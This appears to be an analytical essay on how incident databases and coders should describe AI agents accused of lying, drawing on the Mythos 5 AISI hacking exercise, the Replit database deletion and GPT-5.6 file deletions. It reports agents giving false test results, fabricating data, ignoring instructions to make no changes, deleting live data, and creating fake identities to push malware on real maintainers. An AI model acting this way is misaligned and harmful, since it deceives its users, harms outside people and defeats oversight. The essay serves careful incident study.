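The coder should first check that the error reached the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the software around a model controls what it receives, and that an agent may fail to fix a bug because it never observes all the error messages. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. Public incident databases usually include neither these records nor the agent's chain of thought.

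Even a complete log doesn't quite support "lied". The agent may have misread the error, or produced the sentence that usually ends a task like this one. The case would be much stronger if the agent had written in its reasoning, before replying, that the tests couldn't run and that it would claim a pass to get the work accepted. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. Given such reasoning, a coder could report the plan as well as the false statement, with the usual caution about written reasoning.

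Investigators replay the session from just after the error under several conditions, each with a different incentive. They run each condition 100 times and count the false reports. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| What the investigators change | False reports, agent A | False reports, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| The user will accept "the tests could not run" as a finished task | 8 | 69 |
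| The user can see the test output live | 11 | 71 |
| Only the names of the files | 71 | 68 |

Agent A's false reports mostly disappear when it would lose nothing by being honest, and also when the user would see through them. Changing the file names doesn't reduce them, so the drop isn't a reaction to just any edit. Together with the log, this supports "lied" in the functional sense, because the false statement depended on both what the agent would gain and whether the user was likely to believe it. Agent B gives the same false report whatever the incentive, so "misreported" remains the right verb, and an engineer should look for a fault or a habit from training.

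However, the edits may make the agent suspect a test, and that alone can change its behaviour. Covert actions increased when OpenAI removed reasoning about being evaluated from models' chains of thought, and decreased when it inserted such reasoning. Investigators would therefore need to check whether agent A mentions a test in its reasoning more often in the conditions where it is honest.

### What the Mythos 5 replays established

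The July incident at AISI is a real case with both logs and replays. The agents' task in the exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a small network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. After permitted approaches failed, the agent found that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, and concluded that it could get malware onto that machine through a project there. The project's developers had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent opened an account, submitted malicious code and emailed the maintainers as if it were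 a human user. When an outside developer warned them about the code, the agent created a second account to vouch for the change, which the maintainers never accepted.

Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", and the log alone gives that description considerable support. A single false sentence about tests could be a slip, but an invented reviewer seems to have no purpose except to make someone trust the code. The agent's own records also showed that it controlled both accounts. Elaborate behaviour can therefore justify a stronger verb than a one-line falsehood can, even without replays.

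The log didn't show whether the agent thought the people it was writing to were real. In its reasoning, the agent called them "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that explained the attack, the emails would look more like a bluff in a game. In August, AISI was also unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Three days later, with that question still open, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* had a headline about agents that "went 'rogue' again" with "a heap of deception".

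Järviniemi and colleagues tested the explanation directly. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the agent continue, with another model simulating the internet, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

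With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay (preparing a further step counted as continuing). Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the agent continued in 3 of 25 replays. Supplying the information about the maintainer didn't stop the attack, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

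The evidence that an agent "knew" it was harming someone depends on what the model was asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between answer and action. A coder who writes "knew" should say which question the model answered, and that it answered in a separate replay.

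The agent's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files in their projects. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. Every invalid justification favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

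Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is a different charge from lying. It concerns how the agent reached a conclusion, whereas the fake accounts concern what it told other people. They think the bias favours completing the task, but say their evidence is indirect. Their edits changed what the agent had been told about its target and its limits, but not what the attack would achieve. Replays in which the agent had a permitted route to the flag would test their view more directly.

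In Anthropic's replays, editing the transcript had a larger effect before the attack than during it. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack had begun, the agent stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. This fits AISI's result, since AISI also added its information late, although the two teams edited different kinds of text.

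No press account could have established any of this from the July run alone, because a single run could not show what the agent would have done with better information. Press accounts of the replays also need careful reading. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) opens by stating that the model kept attacking real people's project "even after it was told its targets were real". The model was told this in the replays, where the project was simulated. A coder who relied on that sentence would wrongly record a warning in the July incident, when it was given in an experiment three months later.

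The replays cover only hacking exercises, and much of the analysis depends on the models' answers and reasoning. That reasoning isn't consistent. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in one place that it was dealing with the real GitHub and in another that GitHub was a simulation, so a single excerpt could have supported either belief.

### "Deceptive techniques" in California law

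For some reports, the choice of verb has legal consequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

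The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and this wording doesn't mention belief or consciousness. A functional reading therefore seems natural, though a court could disagree. Whoever files the report has to explain why the incident qualifies by showing what the model did to mislead, that the developer was the target, and that the behaviour was directed at controls or monitoring. They also have to address the evaluation exception and the catastrophic risk. The threshold for that risk is high, roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

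The invented test report would clearly fail, because the agent misled a customer about a payment module. The July incident was much more serious but probably fails too, because Mythos 5 directed its fake identities at outside maintainers rather than at Anthropic's controls. The evaluation exception might not have applied, since AISI designed the exercise to test hacking ability, not to elicit deception. It would apply more clearly to the simulated scenarios that AISI later built to look for such attacks.

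A separate incident that Anthropic investigated is a harder case. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. That doesn't show that the model reasoned this way in order to evade the monitor. If "to subvert" requires a purpose, the reporter would need something like a comparison of the model's reasoning with and without a monitor, whereas the log might be enough if only the effect matters. The wording allows both readings, and members of the public, who can also file reports, would rarely have the evidence for either.

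## Translating the verb into behaviour or mechanism

Most reports arrive without the logs or replays that could justify "lied". A coder can still record what the system did by working out which acts the speaker had in mind and describing those. This takes four steps:

1. Keep the original verb, and the name of whoever used it, in the stored report or in research notes.
2. List the observable acts that the speaker was using the verb for.
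3. Write those acts into the record, and mark as alleged any that nobody has confirmed.
4. Add a mechanism claim only if a source supports one, and attribute it if the source has a stake in it.

The second step takes the most work, because one verb often covers several acts. A user who complains that an agent "lied all week" may mean a false test report, invented customer records and a wrong answer about backups. Each needs its own evidence, and they may have different causes.

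Putting "reportedly" in front of the verb doesn't translate it. "The agent reportedly lied" attributes the accusation to someone else but still implies knowledge and intent. "The agent reportedly stated that the tests had passed" describes the behaviour without implying either.

### The AI Incident Database's rules

An editor who follows Atherton and McGregor's guide carries out most of these steps. The guide's rule that stored reports keep the source's wording covers the first step. Editors remove advertisements, menus and cookie notices, but they keep the publisher's headline and may not paraphrase or "improve" the story.

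Stricter rules apply to the title and description. The description should cover what happened, the AI system's role, who or what was harmed, and any important response. It should leave out speculative motives, technical claims that the sources don't establish, and "the editor's interpretation of intent". The rules on motives and intent exclude "lied" in most cases, and the rule on technical claims should also exclude "hallucinated" when the sources don't support it.

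The rule about intent applies only to the editor's own interpretation. An editor could still write "the user alleged that the agent knew the tests had failed", because the user's accusation is part of what the sources report. Few editors will have room for this, since they have about 500 characters to describe the whole event.

Atherton and McGregor recommend hedging allegations and pending lawsuits with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Once a company has admitted an event, editors should state it directly but remain cautious about any cause or harm still in dispute.

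The guide's template for descriptions has a slot labelled "mechanism", which could mislead editors. Atherton and McGregor use the word broadly, for the way an AI system contributed to harm, so "deleted a live database" would fill the slot. But an editor who takes the word in its engineering sense may feel obliged to supply a cause, and could easily write "misinterpreted the request". The guide warns researchers that an incident title is not a finding of "technical causation", but most people who read a title will never see that warning.

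### The wording of the Replit record

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database while he was using it to build an app. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five press reports. Cybernews's headline ends with "lies to cover its tracks", and the full headline of The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) ends with "told fibs galore". The database also lists Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). Outside the database, LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) used "Lies About Rollback Procedure", and an SFist headline (2025) said the agent "panics".

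The incident happened more than a year before version 2 of the guide, but the record already follows most of the guide's rules. Neither "lied" nor "panicked" appears in the record's title or description. The OECD's incidents monitor also has an entry on the case, written by a language model and titled *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*. The table compares the wordings.

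| Event | Lemkin or the agent | Press headlines | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake data and false test results | "lying about our unit test" (Lemkin) | "told fibs galore" | "produced fabricated test results and fake data" | "fabricated data to cover up the error" |
| Wrong answer about restoring the data | "Replit was wrong" (Lemkin) | "Lies About Rollback Procedure" | "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible" | Not mentioned |
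| Changes after instructions to stop | "constantly ignoring code freezes" (Lemkin) | "goes rogue" | "despite receiving repeated instructions" | "ignored explicit instructions" |
| The command that deleted the data | "I panicked" (the agent) | "panics" | "executed unauthorized destructive commands" | "deleted a live production database" |

A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible for his database, but he tried it and it worked. In the post The Register quotes, he wrote that Replit "was wrong". According to LatestLY, he also asked why Replit had lied, but he put the verb in quotation marks. "Incorrectly claimed" is a fair translation of Lemkin's account, and closer to it than LatestLY's headline.

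He used "lying" without quotation marks for different behaviour. The Register quotes his complaint that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" by covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and by misreporting a unit test (an automated check of one part of a program). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the agent produced a performance report that falsely said nearly all systems were working.

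Both accounts place these acts before the deletion, though Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, dates the complaint to 17 July and The Register dates it to 18 July. That order is a problem for the OECD's summary, in which the agent deleted the database "and fabricated data to cover up the error". The only error the summary mentions is the deletion, and data fabricated before the deletion can't have been made to hide it.

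Lemkin accused the agent of covering up bugs. The language model kept his claim of a cover-up but applied it to the deletion. People make this mistake too. SFist's writer also placed the fake reports and user data after the deletion and described them as an attempt to conceal it. A coder who had listed the acts with their times, as in the second step, would probably have noticed the error.

Sometimes a coder can't find any act behind the verb. Athrappully quotes Lemkin's accusation that the agent "hid and lied about it", apparently meaning the deletion, and the article's headline says the agent denied what it did, but the article quotes no denial. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission, it said it had and listed the damage. A denial may exist in an unpublished part of the conversation, since The Stack notes that Lemkin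 didn't post his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events. Without a quoted denial, a coder has nothing to translate and can only attribute the accusation to Lemkin or leave it out, as the AI Incident Database did.

In screenshots that heise online quotes, the agent itself used the word "panicked", stating that it had run a database command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". A log could confirm that the agent ran the command and that the database appeared empty beforehand. A coder can keep both details and leave out the feeling by writing "According to the agent, it ran the command after the database appeared empty".

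The AI Incident Database's description omits both the panic and the empty database. The second omission loses a useful detail, because an engineer would want to know why the database looked empty before the agent ran the command. The connection might have failed, or something might already have deleted the data. The agent's explanation is weak evidence for any of this, but an investigator could use it to decide what to check.

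"Ignored" is easier to translate. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying he told the agent "11 times in ALL CAPS" not to do it, and heise online reports that a file in the project contained an instruction to make no changes without explicit permission. "Despite receiving repeated instructions" is therefore well supported, while the OECD claims more by using "ignored".

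The words around the verb can mislead too. Both the press and the AI Incident Database say the deletion happened during a "code freeze". In many companies, a freeze includes technical locks that stop anyone from changing the code, so some readers will picture an agent that broke through a lock. Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, so his freeze consisted of written instructions. A coder could avoid this misreading by writing that the deletion happened "after the user had told the agent to make no changes".

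The human-edited record also uses "fabricated", which the editor could have translated further. The word can mean just "made up", but people often use it to mean "made up to deceive", as with fabricated evidence. "Falsely reported that tests had passed" would leave open whether the purpose was to deceive.

### What a behavioural description can lose

"Incorrectly claimed" applies whether or not the system had the right information, which is useful when nobody knows. But if a source has evidence that the system did have it, a coder who writes only "incorrectly claimed" omits the part of the accusation that distinguishes a lie from an error.

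The description probably loses little for the rollback. LatestLY reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" and that Replit would make it search them in future. According to The Stack, Replit's public documentation did explain that a rollback reverses database changes, but this doesn't show that the agent had that information at the time. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered two explanations, that the agent had made up its answer or that it didn't know about the recovery options.

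Lemkin said the agent claimed the unit tests had passed, and that he learned otherwise only when a later process failed and he pressed the agent to explain. If the agent had received the failed results before it reported success, "produced fabricated test results" omits the most serious part of his allegation. The press accounts don't include the test output, so a coder can't tell whether it had.

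An editor can keep the allegation without endorsing it by attributing it in the description, for example by writing that Lemkin accused the agent of doing this deliberately. The editor can also use the note field, which Atherton and McGregor provide for uncertainty that a later editor couldn't easily reconstruct. A note might read: "The user alleged that the agent knew the tests had failed. No test output is public."

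A note is safer if the editor worries that readers will remember the accusation and forget who made it, but a researcher who searches only titles and descriptions won't find it there. If people use the database to look for possible deception, it seems better to put the accusation in the description and attribute it to the user, at least when it is central to the user's account.

The coder should also check what the speaker meant by the verb, which can change within a few days. The Economic Times quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". Soon afterwards he told Fortune that all AIs "lie", again in quotation marks, and that this was "as much a feature as a bug". He added that he should have challenged the agent's answer about the database, and would then have found it was wrong. "Lie" in this looser sense means little more than "produce false statements",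 so the coder can replace it with a behavioural description without losing meaning.

### Mechanism words are causal claims too

Coders need as much evidence for words like "hallucinated", "misinterpreted" and "malfunctioned" as they do for "lied", and the Replit coverage shows how easily people use such words without it. SFist reports that Replit attributed the false rollback answer to "hallucination". That term mostly restates that the answer was false, but it also implies that the falsehood had no purpose, which is the point in dispute. SFist's headline has the agent "hallucinate" a cover-up, which is contradictory because a cover-up requires the purpose that "hallucinate" rules out.

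Masad's remark about the missing documents is more useful because engineers could test it by asking the agent the same question many times, with and without access to the documents, and seeing whether the wrong answer disappears. The coder should still attribute the explanation to Masad. He doesn't mention the rollback answer in the statement that LatestLY quotes, so linking it to the missing documents is an inference, though a natural one.

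"Misinterpreted" requires evidence of how the system read its instructions. Human editors use the word too. A note in the Replit record directs readers to a similar case, which the AI Incident Database titles "Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence" and for which it lists one report. Because "reportedly" comes before "deletes", a reader could easily take the deletion as alleged and the misinterpretation as its established cause. Unless that report shows how the model read the commands, "while carrying out a sequence of commands" would be safer.

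The OECD and the AI Incident Database describe the PocketOS deletion differently. The OECD's entry attributes it to "misinterpreting a routine task", but the agent's account describes a wrong guess about what the deletion would affect, which is not the same as misunderstanding the task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete the database and backups while working on a task in the test environment. This description explains how the agent was able to delete the data but includes no claim about what it understood.

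A machine-written cause can also be published before anyone has investigated the incident. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), dated 12 July, attributes the harm to "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". Four days later, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whose team had looked into a few of the file deletions.

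Sottiaux said most of the deletions happened when users had given the model full access to their computer and turned off the protections that normally confine it. The model then tried to create a temporary folder by changing a setting called HOME, which tells programs where a user's personal files are, and deleted the home folder instead. Nothing in this account involves misreading a user's instructions. The OECD's explanation might still fit other deletions, but the OECD cites no evidence for it in its entry except that the model acted without consent.

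Sottiaux also called the deletion an "honest mistake". This phrase implies a mind as much as "lied" does, but it favours the company. "Honest" rules out deception, and "mistake" implies that the model was trying to do something else. An engineer could use a log to confirm that the setting was changed and the folder deleted, but not that the model was honest. Coders who remove "lied" from users' accounts should also remove "honest" from company statements.

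"Malfunction" is the broadest of these words. It probably appears in the OECD monitor's entries because the OECD's methodology defines incidents to include harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The justification in the monitor's Replit entry refers to "malfunction and misuse" without indicating who misused what, while the summary above it describes a cover-up. A researcher could therefore cite the entry as an example of either deception or a fault.

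If "malfunction" means only that a system did something harmful that nobody wanted, it applies to nearly every accident in the database and doesn't help distinguish between them. In its stricter sense, it means that the system departed from how it normally works, and someone has to show that. Suppose training had rewarded an agent for reporting success whether or not the tests had passed. Its false reports would then result from what it had learned, and an engineer looking for a broken component wouldn't find one.

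When a coder records the most likely cause as the actual one, later researchers can't tell whether anyone investigated it or the coder assumed it. If coders always assume "malfunction", the database can never provide evidence against that assumption. This is a problem even if "malfunction" is more likely to be true than "lied". Defenders of mechanism words may well be right to argue that it is, since software faults are common and lying requires both knowledge and intent.

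Leaving out causes would be a poor solution, because people consult incident records partly to prevent further incidents. *Incident 1672* in the AI Incident Database is an example of a record with a supported mechanism. The software engineer Bruno Lemos reported asking GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent reportedly ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that emptied a table of users in the live database, because the address for the test database pointed to the live one.

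An engineer could check that address in the project's files, and correcting it would prevent a repeat. The hedge is appropriate because the explanation comes from a user's report, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything the model knew or wanted.

The Replit case has a similar explanation. At the time, according to heise online, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, and Masad's main remedy was to separate them. This explains how the agent's command could reach live data, though not why the agent ran it. An editor could include it and still fit the whole case into about 450 characters:

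Replit's AI agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, repeatedly told it to make no changes. At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin said the agent had earlier generated fake data and falsely reported that tests had passed, and he accused it of doing so deliberately. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Replit's CEO said the agent had lacked access to internal documentation.

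"Deleted" no longer needs a "reportedly" here, because Masad publicly confirmed the deletion. The original record hedges both the deletion and the fake data, so readers can't tell that the company had admitted the deletion, while the claim about fake data came only from Lemkin.

The next table applies the same approach to individual verbs. Some of the unsafe translations add a cause or purpose that nobody has established, and others omit what the speaker was complaining about.

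| Verb in the report | Safe translation | Says too much | Says too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about the tests | Reported that the tests had passed; according to the user, they had not | Hallucinated a passing result | Had a testing problem |
| Covered up | Generated fake data, which the user said concealed bugs | Fabricated data to hide the deletion | Produced inaccurate data |
| Panicked | Ran the command after, by its own account, the database appeared empty | Malfunctioned under pressure | Ran a command |
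| Ignored the instruction | Made changes after the user had told it not to | Misinterpreted the instruction | Made changes to the code |
| Made an honest mistake | Deleted the home folder while trying to set up a temporary one | Meant to delete only temporary files | Caused a loss of files |

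## Discarding the verb when the categories have no place for it

The AI Incident Database's description of the Replit case, Incident 1152, rewords the accusations against the agent, but the categories further down the page omit them. These categories, which the database marks as machine-classified, list the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional, and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". An accusation of lying, telling fibs or going rogue appears in each of the five press headlines on the same page.

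"Lied" can be lost without any coder choosing to drop it. Coders pick from a fixed list of categories, and if none of them covers a system having its own purpose, the coding leaves out the accusation, however carefully they read the report. The editors who wrote the description don't control the list either. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, outside contributors supply the sets of categories, called taxonomies, and are responsible for them.

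### Whose intent the human annotators could record

Annotators for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used two versions of a harm taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes the first, in which they rated the "probable level of intent" behind each incident. They chose "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it expected, and "accident" if the harm came from the system acting unexpectedly. Of 100 incidents, they coded 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

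Under these definitions, an agent that deceives everyone responsible for it has caused an accident, because neither the user nor the company expected its false reports. If logs and replays showed that those reports depended on what the agent would gain, "accident" would be even more clearly correct.

The same version has a field for causes within the system. One of its values, "specification", means that the system's behaviour didn't match the true intentions of its designer or operator, and annotators applied it to 45 incidents. It would cover both a lying agent and a recommendation engine that promotes the wrong videos. "Decided" also fits under a listed system function, "cognition", defined as making decisions. But this function describes what the system was built to do, and doesn't mean that the system made a choice during the incident.

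In the second version, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators answer the question "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?", which is about the developer's or deployer's intent. A separate question about "detrimental content" covers misinformation and misrepresented identity. An annotator could record a false statement there, but not whether it served a goal of the system.

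Annotators can add notes, and one note shows how an annotator understood "intentional". Incident 41 in the AI Incident Database concerns Norman, an AI that MIT researchers trained on captions describing gruesome deaths. The annotator wrote that the detrimental training material was "intentional" in the experiment. Few readers will see such notes, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page doesn't chart the answers on intent.

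CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, so it never coded the Replit or PocketOS deletions. Its later research still treats intent as something people have. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents by six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. Chatbots that threatened users count as AI failures, alongside biased image generators and faulty face recognition.

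Hoffmann also assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. She is thinking of developers who may have been careless or reckless, and the assumption is reasonable for them because outsiders rarely know enough about a company's decisions to judge. But "unintentional" in her results is not a finding about an AI system's goals.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has a field for goals, but these are the tasks people gave the system. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* defines them as what the deployed system was trying to achieve, and gives "Translation" and "Face Recognition" as examples. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and "chatbot" (18). If a coding agent concealed a failed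 test, the recorded goal would be code generation.

This taxonomy has no field for intent, and the causes it lists are technical. The most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, and "misinformation generation hazard" has 36. However, annotators can create new tags, so they could add one for deceptive behaviour.

Annotators must also support each label with passages from the report, and can explain their choice in a comment. "Lied" could therefore remain in the record as a quotation attached to a label that doesn't mention lying. Someone reading the record could find the verb, but a count of labels wouldn't include it.

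The workflow may make a new tag less likely, though. Annotators first identify the system's task, then look up earlier incidents with the same task and use their labels as a guide to the likely cause. This helps when a news report contains few technical details. But if earlier annotators recorded every failure of coding tools as a technical fault, the next annotator who looks up coding tools will find only technical faults.

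### An expected outcome of somebody's goal

The Replit labels come from the MIT causal taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative designed it to sort risks described in research papers and policy documents, and the tracker's software now applies it to events. Its *Entity* field gives the main cause as AI, human or other. Its *Intent* field classifies a risk as intentional, unintentional or other. The Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome was not expected from pursuing a goal. "Other" is for risks whose source leaves the intent unclear.

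The definitions don't specify whose goal counts, or who has to expect the outcome. In the Replit case, Lemkin wanted a working app and Replit wanted a satisfied customer. Neither expected false test results, so "unintentional" is correct for both. But if the agent's false reports served to get its work accepted, they were an expected outcome of pursuing that goal, and "intentional" is correct. The deletion might still be unintentional, but the incident gets only one label to cover both the deletion and the false reports.

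The fuller definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page don't settle the question. Their example of an intentional risk is an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the goal is the programmer's. They define an AI-caused risk as one that comes from the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content". Under these definitions, a risk can be caused by an AI but intended by a person.

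Other uses of the taxonomy attribute the goal to the AI system. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from MIT's risk database, includes one about AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. The entry is labeled "AI" and "intentional", and since no person in it wants this outcome, the goal must be the AI's. Another entry, about assistants whose measure of success differs from what people want, has the intent label "other". A system's aim therefore does not always count as intent, even within MIT's own material.

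The AI Incident Database's version also refers to how the risk "is presented". That makes sense for a paper that describes a risk, because the coder is classifying the paper's claim. Applying it literally to news would make the label depend on the journalist's wording, and the Replit headlines present the agent's behaviour as deliberate. The model still labelled the incident "unintentional", possibly because it discounted the headlines, took the goal to be Lemkin's, or coded only the deletion. The incident page doesn't explain the label.

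Unlike the CSET taxonomies, MIT's has a category where a system's own deception could go. Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", mentions manipulation and deception. The misinformation category, 3.1, covers AI systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread false or deceptive information, so a deliberate falsehood doesn't belong there. The fraud category covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others.

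A coder who thinks the evidence is too weak for 7.1 will probably choose 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. That description fits almost any incident in which an agent did something its user didn't want. It also implies that the agent couldn't have done better, which is a claim about mechanism. The Replit reports don't establish that the agent lied when it gave false test results, or that it couldn't have done better.

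### The 127 incidents coded as AI-caused and intentional

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database showed MIT labels for 988 incidents. The cause was labelled AI in 699, human in 281 and other in 8. The intent was labelled unintentional in 560, intentional in 416 and other in 12. The site still showed these totals in August, although its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026), so many incidents had no MIT label there.

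At least 127 incidents were both intentional and caused by AI, although the page doesn't cross-tabulate cause and intent. There were 416 intentional incidents, and only 289 incidents had a cause other than AI (281 + 8). Even if all 289 were intentional, AI must have caused the other 127 intentional incidents (416 − 289). The table shows this extreme case.

| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional or other | Total |
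|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 127 | 572 | 699 |
| Human or other | 289 | 0 | 289 |
| Total | 416 | 572 | 988 |

The true overlap could be much larger, since any accident with a human cause would increase it. A reader could easily mistake these incidents for cases in which an AI system meant to cause harm.

The risk categories suggest otherwise. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", 253 were in the capability subdomain, 7.3. That leaves at most eight for the other subdomains, including 7.1, which covers AIs pursuing their own goals. So at least 119 of the 127 (127 − 8) have a different label.

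This calculation assumes that every incident labelled 7.3 is also in domain 7. If the model had put some 7.3 incidents in another domain, there could be more than eight. Nothing in the totals suggests this, because no subdomain count on the page exceeds the count for its domain, but only the individual records could rule it out.

Most of the 127 are probably cases where a person intended the harm. When a scammer uses an AI-generated video of a celebrity, the AI produces the harmful content and the scammer intends the fraud, so a coder could reasonably choose both "AI" and "intentional". Such cases are common. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems in the whole dataset was generating deepfake videos.

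The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. If "intentional" mostly described the aims of AI systems, there would be no obvious reason for the two shares to rise together.

Individual cases fit this reading too, although not all are misuse. Norman could be coded as AI-caused and intentional because its makers chose the disturbing material. Hoffmann describes online marketplaces, including Amazon India, that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products. The motive in those cases was the company's, although an algorithm ranked the products. Incident 999 in the AI Incident Database lists Instagram and chatbots as the implicated systems, but its label is fraud under "malicious actors", a category defined by what people do with AI.

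These examples can't establish how often the "intentional" label refers to human goals. To find out, a researcher could use the tracker's charts to filter by cause and intent together, then read the reports on every AI-caused, intentional incident and note whose goal the label refers to. Until someone does this, we can only infer that the label mostly refers to human purposes, though the inference is well supported. Treating the figure as 416 cases of AI intent would be a serious misreading.

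Researchers comparing years can also mistake a change in the coding for a trend in incidents. In March 2025, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents in domain 7 and 157 under malicious actors. By July 2026, the domain 7 count had fallen to 261 and the malicious actors count had risen to 283. New incidents can't reduce a running total, so someone must have relabelled or removed some of the old ones.

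The tracker's more recent figures don't resolve the ambiguity. In November 2026, when the tracker covered 1,600 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the intentional share at about half, compared with 42% in the database's July totals. It warns users to treat such patterns as only indicative.

### What the June 2026 validation tested

The tracker's pilot study, published in June 2026, is the main evidence that its labels match human judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative selected one incident from each of the seven domains, plus a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and coded them separately, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then settled their disagreements, and the team compared eight models' answers with the agreed ones.

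For categories with a natural order, the team used a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Before their discussion, the reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Four of the eight models scored below zero on the AI Act levels when compared with the agreed answers.

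The causal taxonomy looked much easier. On exact matches, every model comfortably exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers. After changes to the instructions for the AI Act, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies. When the team repeated a classification, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The causal result provides little evidence about intent. The score combines 30 ratings, three for each incident, and only ten concern intent. Another ten concern timing, and a model that always answered "after deployment" would be right for 97% of the incidents in the database's July totals (958 of 988).

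The exact-match rate also isn't corrected for chance. Two coders who assigned labels at random, in the proportions found in the July totals, would agree on timing 94% of the time, on cause 58% and on intent 50%, an average of 67%. The pilot's ten incidents may have had different proportions, but a high combined score could still hide poor agreement on intent.

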